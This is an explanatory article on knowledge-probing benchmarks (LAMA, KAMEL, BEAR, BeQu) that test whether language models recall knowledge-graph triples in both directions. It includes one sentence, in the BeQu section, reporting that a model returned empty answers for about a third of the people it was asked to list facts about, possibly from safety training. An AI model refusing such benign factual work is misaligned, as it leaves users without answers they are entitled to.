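# Testing whether language models have internalised knowledge-graph triples: subject-verb-object completion and its limits

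## Triples, language models and the question the tests ask

Subject-verb-object completion tests which facts a language model learned during training. A researcher takes a fact from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, then hides the subject or the object and asks the model to fill it in. For example, the researcher might give the model "The capital of Malta is" and see whether it answers "Valletta". The test is easy to run and needs no access to the model's training text or inner workings, so it suits commercial models whose makers disclose neither. The results are hard to interpret, because a model can arrive at "Valletta" in several ways, and not all of them count as knowing the fact.

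### Knowledge graphs

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, such as (Malta, capital, Valletta). Safavi and Koutra (2021) give a formal definition in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, a review of the field. In a triple (s, r, o), the subject s and the object o come from a set E of entities and the relation r comes from a set R of relation types, so every triple belongs to E × R × E. The same entity can be the subject of some triples and the object of others, so the triples form a network. Other writers call the relation the verb, the property or the predicate.

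Many of the triples used in tests come from Wikidata and DBpedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, launched Wikidata in 2012. Volunteers write and correct its entries, which numbered more than 123 million by October 2026. Two German universities started DBpedia and published its first dataset in 2007. DBpedia's software extracts facts from the structured parts of Wikipedia pages, chiefly the panels of key facts beside the articles. By June 2021, DBpedia held more than 850 million triples.

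Both graphs give each item a URI (uniform resource identifier), because ordinary names are ambiguous. Wikidata has two items named "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for an album, and only the identifier tells them apart. DBpedia's URIs are readable, because Malta's ends in "Malta" and Valletta's in "Valletta". Wikidata uses arbitrary codes. Malta is Q233, Valletta is Q23800 and the relation "capital" is P36, so the triple is (Q233, P36, Q23800). Anyone who knows some geography and the DBpedia format could write the DBpedia triple, but to write the Wikidata one they would also have to remember the codes.

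The identifiers stand for things, not words. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the latest draft of the web's standard format for such data, defines a graph as a set of triples. W3C treats asserting a triple as claiming that the relation holds between the things its subject and object denote. A triple therefore has no wording of its own, so "Malta's capital is Valletta" and "Valletta, the Maltese capital" express the same one. But a language model encounters the fact only in a particular wording, which causes much of the trouble with the tests.

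Relations also differ in cardinality, the number of items they can join at each end. "Capital" is close to one-to-one, and *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) uses it as the example of that type. "Born in" is many-to-one, because Dante was born in only one city, Florence, but many other people were born there too. "Occupation" is many-to-many, since Marie Curie was both a physicist and a chemist and each profession has many members. Cardinality affects what counts as a right answer. If a researcher hides Dante in (Dante, born in, Florence) and accepts only "Dante", a model that answers "Botticelli" is marked wrong even though Botticelli was also born in Florence.

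Even "capital" is only roughly one-to-one. A capital may move, and Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single value* uses "capital" to illustrate a relation whose value can change. A graph can also include past states, so one city may be the capital of several subjects. One set of test questions on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, includes the triple (Republic of China 1912–1949, capital, Nanjing). Valletta was the capital of the British colony of Malta before independence in 1964, so a graph with a separate item for the colony would have two correct subjects for Valletta.

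SPARQL is the standard language for querying graphs of this kind. In the simplest query, the user writes a triple with a variable in place of one part, such as (Malta, capital, ?x), and the software returns whatever completes a stored triple (Library Carpentry, *Introduction to querying*). A completion test gives a language model the same unfinished triple, but the model contains no list of triples to search.

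### How a language model comes by a fact

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers have the network predict the tokens (words or fragments of words) in an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Nobody marks which sentences state facts. If the model learns something about Malta, it is because doing so made text about Malta easier to predict.

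A model may have been trained on the Malta triple as an English sentence, as a line in a data file, or as both. Safavi and Koutra note that training text such as Wikipedia contains statements much like those in a knowledge graph. Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025), in *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, add that pretraining often includes portions of the graphs themselves. Where developers keep the training text private, outsiders cannot check whether it contains the triple.

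What the model practises depends on the prediction task. A next-token model, such as those of the GPT and Llama families, predicts each token from the tokens before it. The probability it gives to a text w₁ … w_N is a product in which every factor looks only backwards:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N−1)

A masked model, of which Google's BERT (2018) is the best known, fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. For a hidden word at position i it estimates

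p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ−1, wᵢ+1, …, w_N)

Suppose the training text states Malta's capital only once, in the sentence "The capital of Malta is Valletta". A next-token model is trained on this sentence to predict "Valletta" after "The capital of Malta is". When it has to predict "Malta", the only preceding words are "The capital of", and any country would fit. The sentence therefore doesn't train it to get from Valletta to Malta, which would require another sentence, such as "Valletta is the capital of Malta". A masked model can be trained in both directions on the original sentence, since training may hide "Valletta" on one occasion and "Malta" on another.

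Almost all current chat models are next-token models, so the difference matters for any test that hides the subject. When a model trained on a fact in one order cannot supply it in the other, researchers call this the reversal curse.

### One triple, two tests

The SV? test gives the model the subject and the relation, and the model supplies the object. The prompt usually comes from a template, a sentence with blanks such as "The capital of [subject] is [object]". With Malta as the subject, the prompt becomes "The capital of Malta is ___". A second dataset on Hugging Face has a prompt like this for Uzbekistan, labelled with P36, Wikidata's code for the relation.

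"Valletta" is the right answer. "Sliema", another Maltese town, and "Rome" are wrong, though both are the right type of answer. Because a next-token model only continues the sentence, it might also produce "a fortified port", which is true of Valletta but useless to the researcher. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the researcher scores the test.

In a ?VO test, the researcher gives the relation and the object, and the model supplies the subject. A masked model can fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, as in "The capital of ___ is Valletta". A next-token model needs the gap at the end, so the researcher rewords the sentence as "Valletta is the capital of ___". Petroni and colleagues hid only objects, but noted that researchers can also test for subjects by adding the reverse relation, as with "contains" and "contained by". With the relation reversed, the ?VO test for Malta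 is an SV? test of the triple (Valletta, capital of, Malta).

Ranaldi and colleagues show the model the triple itself, with one slot masked, instead of a sentence. Their prompt asks the model to use its knowledge of DBpedia triples to fill the slot with an existing DBpedia URI, and tells it to return only the URI and not to invent one. This works because most current models get further training after pretraining to follow instructions. It also lets the model fail in new ways, such as by returning a well-formed URI that identifies nothing.

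| Test | What the model gets | Right answer | Some wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV?, sentence | The capital of Malta is ___ | Valletta | Sliema; Rome |
| ?VO, sentence | Valletta is the capital of ___ | Malta | Italy; Gozo |
| SV?, DBpedia | (Malta, capital, ___) | the URI for Valletta | the URI for Sliema; a URI that does not exist |
| ?VO, DBpedia | (___, capital, Valletta) | the URI for Malta | the URI for Italy; a URI that does not exist |
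| SV?, Wikidata | (Q233, P36, ___) | Q23800 | Q405, which is the Moon |
| ?VO, Wikidata | (___, P36, Q23800) | Q233 | Q405 |

The Wikidata rows show why a wrong answer is hard to interpret. A model that completes the English sentence correctly may still give the wrong number because it knows the fact but not the identifier. Ranaldi and colleagues distinguish the two by putting the link between a name and its identifier (such as the Moon and Q405) in its own category, "lexical" knowledge, and testing it separately.

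A researcher could also hide the relation and ask what connects Malta and Valletta, but neither team does. Petroni and colleagues objected that people can word most relations in many ways, so it is unclear which answer should count as correct. Ranaldi and colleagues thought the test would be too easy, because the questions from which they drew their triples use a few relations, such as "instance of", so often.

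### What "internalise" can mean

In their review, Safavi and Koutra write of models "internalizing" relational knowledge and report broad disagreement over what that knowledge is. They think this is partly because each group of researchers decides for itself what a model ought to "know". At least three meanings are in use.

By the least demanding standard, continuation, a model has internalised a triple if it can supply the missing last word of a sentence that states the fact. Petroni and colleagues use a similar working definition, in which a model knows a fact if it can predict the hidden object in sentences that express it. A model could meet the continuation standard by memorising one sentence from a geography website, much as a child can finish a line of a song in a language they don't speak.

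A stricter meaning is flexible recall, where the model has to give the fact under wording it is unlikely to have met, and in either direction. It should answer "Valletta" when asked which city the Maltese chose for their parliament, and "Malta" when asked which country has its government in Valletta. Under this meaning, the model has the fact itself and not just one sentence about it, which is closer to what a triple is. A model might meet only one of these requirements, for example by coping with any number of paraphrases but failing when the question is reversed.

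The third meaning is that the model can use the fact in another task. For example, someone asks for a plan for a day in the capital of Malta, and the model plans a day in Valletta. Ranaldi and colleagues include this in their term "protoknowledge", which covers both memorising information in pretraining and reusing it in another task without special training for that task. Their other task is turning an English question into a SPARQL query. For a question about Malta's capital, a model that isn't given a list of URIs has to produce the identifiers for Malta and for "capital" and put each in the right place in the query.

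These three standards don't quite form a sequence in which meeting one means meeting those before it. A model might plan the day in Valletta well, which takes it from Malta to the city, and still fail to name the country when it starts from the city. It would then meet the standard for use but only half of the standard for flexible recall.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Malta is ___" with "Valletta". It may have memorised one sentence, it may be able to give the fact under any wording and starting from either Malta or Valletta, or it may be able to use the fact in a travel plan or a query. All three hypotheses predict the answer with near certainty, so seeing it barely changes the odds between them. The answer does count against the possibility that the model has learned nothing about Malta, but only to the extent that a guess would have missed. To separate the three hypotheses,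 a researcher needs a prompt on which they predict different answers.

Researchers hold three views of what completions show. Ranaldi and colleagues treat correct ones as signs of knowledge that the model can reuse in other tasks. The opposing view is that many correct answers come from guessing and word association. Petroni and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results, suggesting that a model may simply have learned that certain names occur together. The third view is that the tests undercount what models store. It comes from the same team's argument that their scores were a lower bound, since a better-worded prompt might have produced an answer that theirs missed. The views differ on whether a model that recalls a fact in one direction can recall it in the other, why models do better on popular items, and whether anyone can tell a correct completion from recited text.

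## How a completion test is built and scored

To run a completion test, a researcher chooses triples, turns them into prompts, gives them to a model, decides which answers count as correct and averages the results. These choices can affect the score as much as the model does. In one 2022 paper, OPT-13b, a next-token model with 13 billion parameters, scored 53% under one test design and 18% under another.

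### LAMA

Petroni and colleagues published the founding design, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), in 2019. Most later tests keep its outline and change one or two steps.

The team took its facts from four sources. Google-RE is a set of facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand, and LAMA uses three of its relations (place of birth, date of birth and place of death). T-REx consists of Wikidata triples that software has matched to Wikipedia sentences. ConceptNet holds everyday knowledge, such as the fact that ravens can fly. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and the team rewrote 305 of these questions as sentences with a blank. T-REx supplies most of the facts, with 34,039 across 41 relations and at most 1,000 per relation. Later researchers have mostly used only the T-REx facts, and the scores below come from them. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so it probably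 contained nearly all of these facts.

The team wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for place of birth. Another wording would have given a somewhat different score. They kept only objects that are a single token, which includes "Florence" but excludes "New York". To get longer answers, a researcher has to choose several more settings, such as how many possible continuations to search and how to correct for length, and the team thought these would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure.

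For each blank, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The vocabularies ranged from about 30,000 tokens for BERT to about 800,000 for ELMo, an older model. A larger vocabulary makes it harder for the right token to rank first, so the team ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their models shared.

The score is precision at k, or P@k. A fact scores 1 if the right object is among the model's k highest-ranked tokens, and 0 otherwise. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large (the larger of the study's two BERT models) ranked Rome first and Florence second. The right answer is Florence, so the fact scores 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2.

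Some prompts have several right answers. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the stored answer was Uganda, but BERT-large ranked India above it, and Kenya has relations with India too. The team therefore removed all the other valid objects in the data from the list before ranking. This works only when the data include those other answers. If the triple for India is there, India is removed and Uganda moves up to first place. If it is missing, India stays and the model scores 0 for a true answer.

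The last step is the average. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, write it out as

P@k = (1/n) × Σᵢ (1/|Rᵢ|) × Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∈ Rᵢ 1[y ∈ Vₖ(x)]

Here n is the number of relations, Rᵢ is the set of facts under relation i, and Vₖ(x) is the set of k tokens the model ranks highest for prompt x. The bracket is 1 if the correct answer y is in Vₖ(x) and 0 otherwise. Each relation has the same weight however many facts it contains, so LAMA's two one-to-one relations have almost 5% of the weight in the average with less than 3% of the T-REx facts.

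For comparison, Petroni and colleagues scored some simpler methods. One always gives the objects that occur most often under the relation in the test data. Another is a relation extractor, a program that reads sentences and pulls triples out of them. The team gave it the Wikipedia sentences that state the facts, and in one version also solved for it the problem of matching names to entities. This is how they compared at k = 1, in per cent:

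| T-REx relations | Facts | BERT-large | Most frequent object | Extractor, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (2 relations) | 937 | 74.5 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| Many-to-one (23) | 20,006 | 34.2 | 23.9 | 33.8 |
| Many-to-many (16) | 13,096 | 24.3 | 22.0 | 36.7 |
| All 41 | 34,039 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 33.8 |

The overall score supported the paper's argument, because BERT-large came close to a purpose-built system without any training for the task. But its lead over the most-frequent-object method varied by type of relation. It led by more than 70 points on one-to-one relations but by only two on many-to-many relations, so the many-to-many scores are weak evidence that it recalled particular facts. The two next-token models in the study scored 18.3% and 8.9%, below the most-frequent-object method. However, they were trained on about 100 million words and BERT on 3.3 billion, so comparing their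 scores with BERT's doesn't show much about which type of model is better at storing facts.

LAMA hides only the object of each triple because its answers must be single tokens. The wordings of relations run to several tokens, as do many subjects, such as Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. To test for subjects, a researcher has to add the inverse relation.

LAMA already includes one pair of inverse relations, Wikidata's "capital" (P36) and "capital of" (P1376). These are its only two one-to-one relations, so the 74.5% score for one-to-one relations averages a test that goes from country to city with one that goes from city to country. For most other relations, such as "born in", the inverse prompt would have many right answers.

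### KAMEL: longer answers, and more than one

The single-token rule excludes many facts. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, counted how many of LAMA's facts a researcher would have to drop to test other models, which split words differently. For RoBERTa-base, a common masked model, the average was 63% per relation, and for "capital" it was 90%. The rule also skews the test towards easy facts, because an answer that is a single token in every model's vocabulary must be a common word, such as the name of a country or a big city.

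*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) drops the rule that answers must be a single token, because it is designed for next-token models, which can generate an answer of any length. It covers 234 Wikidata relations with 200 questions each, all about facts that Wikipedia mentions. It leaves out triples in which the subject reveals the object, such as (Kenya national rugby league team, sport, rugby league).

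The prompt is a question, for example "What languages does Natalie Portman speak?". It follows up to ten questions of the same kind with their answers, which show the model how to separate several answers and where to stop. The examples also clarify what the question means, as Adolphs and colleagues had shown on LAMA the year before. "Neuer plays for ___" could be completed with the goalkeeper's club or his country, but after "Ronaldo plays for Portugal" the answer should clearly be a country. When they put ten examples with similar subjects before each LAMA prompt, BERT-large's score rose from about 32% to 44.8%, but its score on one-to-one relations, which are rarely ambiguous, fell from 74.5% to 68.7%.

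In KAMEL a question can have up to ten right answers, and the score measures how far the model's list overlaps with the stored one. Wikidata lists five languages for Portman. Suppose the model gives four, of which three are right. Its precision (the share of its answers that are right) is 3/4, and its recall (the share of the right answers that it gave) is 3/5. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

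Kalo and Fichtel also accept Wikidata's alternative names, so "USA" counts as a match for "United States of America". They average F1 within each relation and then across relations.

Of the five models Kalo and Fichtel tested, OPT-13b did best, scoring 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on KAMEL. KAMEL's extra relations explain only a small part of the drop, because OPT-13b still scored only 24.0% on KAMEL for the 40 relations that the two tests share. Most of the drop comes from KAMEL's facts, which Kalo and Fichtel sampled at random, so many concern obscure places. OPT-13b scored 0% on "shares border with", where most questions are about small municipalities. A method that always gives the most common answer scored 9.7%.

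The models did badly on questions with several right answers, with an average F1 between 1% and 5% when there were three or more. Kalo and Fichtel point out that this is partly because most of the worked examples in the prompts had only one answer. Even a model that knew all five of Portman's languages would get an F1 of only 0.33 if it followed the examples and gave one. The models were also small by later standards, so the 17.6% applies to models from 2022, not current ones.

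### BEAR: scoring whole statements

KAMEL can't test masked models, which don't generate free text, and LAMA's blanks suit next-token models badly. Wiland and colleagues wanted one test for both. For each fact they prepare a fixed list of candidate objects, put each one into the template, and see which finished statement the model finds most probable. In their illustration, the log-likelihoods (logarithms of the probabilities) are:

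| Statement | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 |

Kampala has the highest value, so the model gets the item right. For a next-token model, the log-likelihood of a statement x is the sum over its tokens:

log P(x) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

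A masked model has no probability for a whole sentence, so BEAR uses a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The researcher hides one token at a time and adds up how well the model fills each gap from the text on both sides:

PLL(x) = Σₜ log P(xₜ | all the other tokens of x)

When a word consists of several tokens, the researcher also hides the later ones. Otherwise the end of "souvenir" would give away its beginning.

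What matters is the probability of the answer given the template. The candidates for an item share the same template t and subject, so the researcher can work with the whole statement instead:

log P(a | t) = log P(a, t) − log P(t)

The last term is the same for every candidate a, so it doesn't affect the ranking. When Wiland and colleagues scored only the answer's tokens instead, accuracy dropped significantly. Averaging over the tokens also tended to give worse results than summing them, because the later pieces of a long word are easy to predict from the first, which raises the average.

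BEAR avoids multiple right answers by leaving out many-to-many relations. Its main dataset has 7,731 facts under 60 relations, of which 46 are many-to-one and 14 one-to-one. The many-to-one relations have about 23 candidates on average, and the one-to-one relations have up to 60. Each candidate is the right answer equally often, whereas under LAMA's "continent" relation, Antarctica is the answer for 72% of the facts. Random guessing would score 4.7%. In 2024, BERT-large scored 19.9%, GPT-2 models between 13.5% and 26.2%, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters 66.9%.

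These numbers aren't comparable with KAMEL's, because in BEAR the right answer is always on the list. In the Uganda example, a model that had learned only that Kampala is in Africa would get the item right, since the other three cities are in Asia and South America. Scores also depend on the length of the list. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested GPT-2 Large on BEAR's one-to-one relations with only five candidates per fact, and it got 49% right. It had scored about 20% with the full list in 2024.

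### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

BEAR is still in use, mostly on open models, because it requires the probability of every token in a statement. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, combined it with counts of how often each fact occurs in a model's training text. Kissling and colleagues used it to study whether models are confident when they are right. They reported scores of 62.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 53.9% for Gemma 3 12B and 51.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. All three models have at most 12 billion parameters, so these scores show little about the largest models of 2026.

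*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) uses a translated descendant of LAMA in which the model chooses between the stored object and a pool of wrong ones. The researchers kept only 15 relations, partly because in some languages the template didn't end with the object. They also dropped relations that were too broad or ambiguous. With "G20 consists of ___", for example, the pool of wrong objects could contain Germany, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

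An annual competition, scored much like KAMEL, has run since 2022. It began as the LM-KBC challenge and became a shared task at the AKBC (automated knowledge base construction) workshop in 2026. Under the 2026 rules, teams may use any open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total but may not look anything up (AKBC, 2026). The model gets a subject and one of six relations and must return the complete set of objects. The set may be empty, as it is for countries that share a land border with New Zealand. The organisers' scoring program accepts alternative names, allows numbers to be off by 5%, and computes an F1 score for each question.

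*REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes one entry, which used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It scored 0.62 overall, against 0.30 for the organisers' baseline. It scored 0.95 on land borders but only 0.23 on the capacity of stadiums and other venues. One of the six relations links an award to its winners. This is the inverse of Wikidata's "award received", so it amounts to a ?VO test that requires every subject. The system scored 0.37 on this relation, even though it went through the winners period by period in six separate prompts. The test had only ten awards, so this score is rough.

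Other researchers let the model choose which facts to state. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, argue that a fixed set of questions can only reveal knowledge its designers thought to ask about. In their benchmark, BeQu, they give a model the name of a subject, such as a person or an event, and ask for all the triples it knows about that subject. A second model then checks the triples against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of the model's triples that these texts support. To measure recall, software extracts about 110 triples per subject from the same texts, and the second model checks how many of them follow from what the first model wrote.

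Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models in September and October 2026. Gemini 3 Flash had the best F1, 0.452, with 64% precision and 35% recall. GPT-5 Nano had 93% precision but only 9% recall. Precision and recall both depend on the reference texts and the checking model, which agreed with human raters in 80% of cases. A true statement that the texts don't mention counts as unsupported. Refusals may also lower recall. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which they suspect is a side effect of safety training.

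BeQu always starts from the subject, so it doesn't test recall from object to subject. Ranaldi and colleagues' 2025 tests, in which the model fills a slot with a DBpedia identifier, cover both directions.

### Why the two directions are not equally hard

For most relations, running a test in both directions would give two different scores even for a model with a perfect memory.

Suppose a graph stores the citizenship of a million people, 5,000 of them Maltese, and a model has memorised all of it. Each person has only one citizenship. In the SV? test, the researcher names each of the 5,000 and asks for the country. Each question has one right answer, and the model scores 100%.

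In the ?VO test, the researcher hides the person, and the prompt becomes "___ is a citizen of Malta". The prompt is the same for all 5,000 triples, so the model can't tell which person the researcher has hidden. If only the stored subject of each triple counts, any Maltese person the model names will be right for only one of the 5,000 triples, so the expected score is 0.02%.

If the researcher accepts any Maltese citizen, the perfect memory scores 100% again, but so does a model that has learned the name of only one Maltese citizen and gives it 5,000 times. To score 100% on the SV? test, a model must have learned 5,000 separate facts. The change in scoring rule alone therefore takes ?VO from nearly impossible to much easier than SV?.

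Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between the two directions. Imagine drawing a triple at random from all those with relation r. Then

P(s | r, o) = P(o | s, r) × P(s | r) / P(o | r)

The left side is what a ?VO test needs, the probability of a subject given the relation and the object. P(o | s, r) is what an SV? test needs. P(s | r) is how often the subject comes up under this relation, and P(o | r) is how often the object does:

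P(o | r) = Σₛ′ P(o | s′, r) × P(s′ | r)

For a perfect memory, P(o | s, r) is 1 for each Maltese citizen and 0 for everyone else. If all million people are equally likely to come up, P(s | r) is 0.000001 and P(o | r) is 0.005. So

P(s | r, o) = 1 × 0.000001 / 0.005 = 0.0002

This is the 0.02% given earlier. In a one-to-one relation, each object appears as often as its one subject, so P(s | r) equals P(o | r), and a model with perfect recall gives the correct answer a probability of 1 in both directions. Capitals are therefore a much fairer test of the two directions than citizenship.

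A researcher could also apply LAMA's rule to subjects by removing the other 4,999 Maltese citizens and checking whether the remaining one ranks first. A perfect memory would then score 100%, and a model that had learned only one Maltese person could no longer score well by always giving that name. But the rule requires a complete list of citizens and a ranking of every person's name. It also favours famous subjects if the model gives wrong answers even a small probability. Suppose the model gives a 100% chance that an obscure violinist is Maltese and a 0.1% chance that a famous foreign singer is. Suppose also that the singer comes up 2,000 times as often, so that P(s | r) is 0.002 for the singer and 0.000001 for the violinist. The numerator of Bayes' rule is then 0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002 for the singer and 1 × 0.000001 = 0.000001 for the violinist. The singer ranks higher, so the model fails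 even though it has learned the violinist's citizenship.

There is some experimental evidence that accepting any valid answer makes questions easier. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers, any one of which is accepted. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years, so the team could change the number of right answers by changing only the years. Llama 3.1 70B got 48.0% right when there was one valid answer and 61.7% when there were six. When the team sampled several answers to the same question, its answers also agreed with each other less as the number of valid answers grew. This fits the calculation above, in which the probability is spread over all the right answers.

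Bayes' rule also shows that BEAR's scoring mixes the two directions. Kissling and colleagues, who added templates to BEAR, give the example "[Y] wrote [X]", where Y is the hidden object. To test whether a model knows who wrote *War and Peace*, the researcher compares the probabilities it gives to whole statements such as "Tolstoy wrote War and Peace". A next-token model computes this probability as the probability of "Tolstoy" times the probability of "wrote War and Peace" after "Tolstoy". That product is the numerator of Bayes' rule with subject and object swapped. A model that can only recall the book from Tolstoy's name would therefore pass a test meant to check whether it can recall Tolstoy from the book.

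The rule describes a single consistent set of probabilities over triples. Language models assign probabilities to wordings, and nothing in their training forces their answers to "Joseph is a citizen of ___" and "___ is a citizen of Malta" to be consistent with each other. A low ?VO score might therefore come from the reversal curse, cardinality or both. Researchers who want to attribute a low score to the reversal curse first have to rule out cardinality, for example by using one-to-one relations.

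The table sets out the main designs and the mistakes to which each is prone.

| Design | What the model has to do | Who supplies the candidates | What counts as correct | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, 2019 | Fill a one-token blank in a sentence | The researchers (about 21,000 tokens) | The stored object ranks first once other listed answers are gone | A true answer missing from the dataset counts as wrong |
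| KAMEL, 2022 | Answer a question after seeing worked examples | The model | Overlap with the stored answers, measured by F1 | The model copies the number of answers in the examples and leaves out others that it knows |
| BEAR, 2024 | Give a probability to each of several statements | The researchers (5 to 60 objects) | The true statement is the most probable | The model finds the answer by eliminating the others |
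| MACE, 2026 | Name one of several valid answers | The model | Any valid answer | One well-known answer passes for knowledge of them all |
| AKBC shared task, 2026 | Give the complete set of objects, which may be empty | The model | Overlap with the stored set, measured by F1 | A model that knows nothing about a person gives no place of death and is right because the person is alive |
| BeQu, 2026 | List everything it knows about a subject | The model | A second model finds support in reference texts | A cautious model looks ignorant, and true statements that the texts don't mention count as unsupported |

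## The view that models hold triples as reusable knowledge

Some researchers take a correct completion as a sign that the model has a fact it can use elsewhere, for example in writing a database query. Since a memorised sentence would produce the same word, a second task that depends on the same fact would give better evidence. If a model tends to succeed at both tasks or fail at both, it is more plausible that both rely on one stored fact. Ranaldi and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2025, measuring how much of a knowledge graph a model had memorised and then checking whether the model used the same content when it translated questions into SPARQL.

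### Codes and classes

Ranaldi and colleagues divide protoknowledge into three forms, lexical, hierarchical and topological, and have a separate test for each.

The first test of the lexical form, which links names to identifiers, used the 200 most common entities in Wikidata. GPT-4 matched name and identifier for 29 of the 39 most popular (74%) and 78 of the other 161 (48%), while Llama 3 70B matched 14 and 31. On the 100 most common relations, GPT-4 got 81 right and Llama 3 70B got 38. The team also tested two Llama models, but not GPT-4, on 1,000 Wikidata items drawn at random. Llama 3 70B got 24 right, all from the more popular half, and Llama 3 8B got three. These models had therefore memorised identifiers for some famous items and almost no others.

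The direction of the test is unclear. The paper describes the model turning a name into a code, but the prompt in its appendix gives the code and asks for the English label. Recognising Q405 as the Moon is probably easier than producing the code from the name.

Hierarchical protoknowledge concerns classes and subclasses, such as Person and Astronaut in DBpedia's ontology (its system of classes). Ranaldi and colleagues asked the model to list all direct subclasses of a top-level class and to name the parent of a given subclass. Since the ontology stores the triple (Astronaut, subclass of, Person), naming the parent is an SV? test, and listing the subclasses is a ?VO test in which the model must give every matching subject.

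GPT-4 was much better at naming a class's parent than at listing its subclasses. It named the right parent for 94% of the 36 subclasses of Person, but given Person, it listed only 53% of them. For Work the figures were 100% and 58%, and for Organisation 92% and 69%. Ranaldi and colleagues had argued that finding the parent needs more abstraction, because the ontology has no "superclass of" relation. But each subclass has only one parent, and the possible parents are few and broad. A model can guess "Person" from the meaning of "astronaut" without having seen any of DBpedia. Listing the subclasses is better evidence that a model has learned DBpedia, because the choice of classes is partly convention. For example, DBpedia puts Journalist directly under Person, while Wikidata puts it under Writer.

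### The SV? and ?VO tests

Ranaldi and colleagues define topological protoknowledge as the ability to follow paths of several steps through a graph. They measure it with SV? and ?VO tests on single triples.

The triples come from QALD-9 Plus, a set of questions in ordinary language with parallel versions for DBpedia and Wikidata. Each question has a SPARQL query that answers it. The team extracted every entity-relation pair from these queries, masked the other end of the triple, and asked the model to fill the gap with an existing URI. They checked each completed triple with an ASK query, which returns true if the graph contains the triple and false otherwise. A perfect match completes the triple correctly. A soft match is an entity related to the one in the prompt in some other way, such as Sliema for the capital of Malta.

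The score for a question is called SPS, for Speculative Protoknowledge for SPARQL:

SPS = |T_predicted ∩ T_Q| / |T_Q|

Here T_Q is the set of entity-relation pairs that the reference query Q needs, and T_predicted is the set of pairs that the model completed with a valid triple. Take an invented question, "Which politicians born in the capital of Malta belong to the Labour Party?" The query has four parts:

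- (Malta, capital, ?city)
- (?person, born in, ?city)
- (?person, occupation, politician)
- (?person, party, Labour Party)

The "born in" line has an unknown at both ends, so it can't be tested. That leaves three pairs. If the model answers "Valletta" for the capital, "Angela Merkel" for a politician, and a member of the rival Nationalist Party for the Labour Party, the first two answers give valid triples and the third does not, so SPS = 2/3.

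In the example, Merkel counts as a success because ASK accepts any true completion, even though she doesn't belong in the answer. The score also leaves out the only line that requires the model to connect two facts, the one linking a person to a city. A model could therefore score 1 without being able to follow a path, so SPS doesn't measure topological protoknowledge as the team defines it.

These are the shares of perfect matches, in per cent:

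| Model | DBpedia, SV? | DBpedia, ?VO | Wikidata, SV? | Wikidata, ?VO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.88 | 39.84 | 28.77 | 17.37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.55 | 50.00 | 16.77 | 10.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.16 | 25.45 | 7.81 | 8.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.17 | 26.36 | 11.77 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.50 | 10.00 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.83 | 10.00 | 11.25 | 0.00 |

GPT-4 (GPT-4o, according to the paper's list of versions) did best everywhere except on ?VO with DBpedia, where GPT-3.5 led by ten points. Larger Llama models usually beat smaller ones, but Llama 3.1 8B was slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 70B on SV? with DBpedia.

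Reading much into the gaps between SV? and ?VO would be unwise, because they may come partly from how the scores were averaged. For Llama 3 70B on DBpedia, Ranaldi and colleagues report 39.16% and 25.45% on the two tests but a combined score of 58.50%. A combined score that pooled the same triples would lie between the other two, so the three columns can't all be averages over the same triples.

The gap between the two graphs is easier to explain. Wikidata's codes add steps, because the model has to decode the subject and relation, recall the fact, and then write the object's code. GPT-4's lexical scores suggest how often these translations fail. If it handles 74% of entity codes and 81% of relation codes, and the errors are independent, it translates all three codes correctly 0.74 × 0.81 × 0.74 ≈ 44% of the time. Multiplying that by its 59% score on DBpedia predicts about 26% on Wikidata,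 close to the actual 28.77%. The calculation is rough, because 74% applies only to the most popular entities, and using the average over all 200 (53.5%) lowers the prediction to 14%. Still, forgotten codes alone could explain the whole drop, in which case the Wikidata scores show little about which facts GPT-4 knows.

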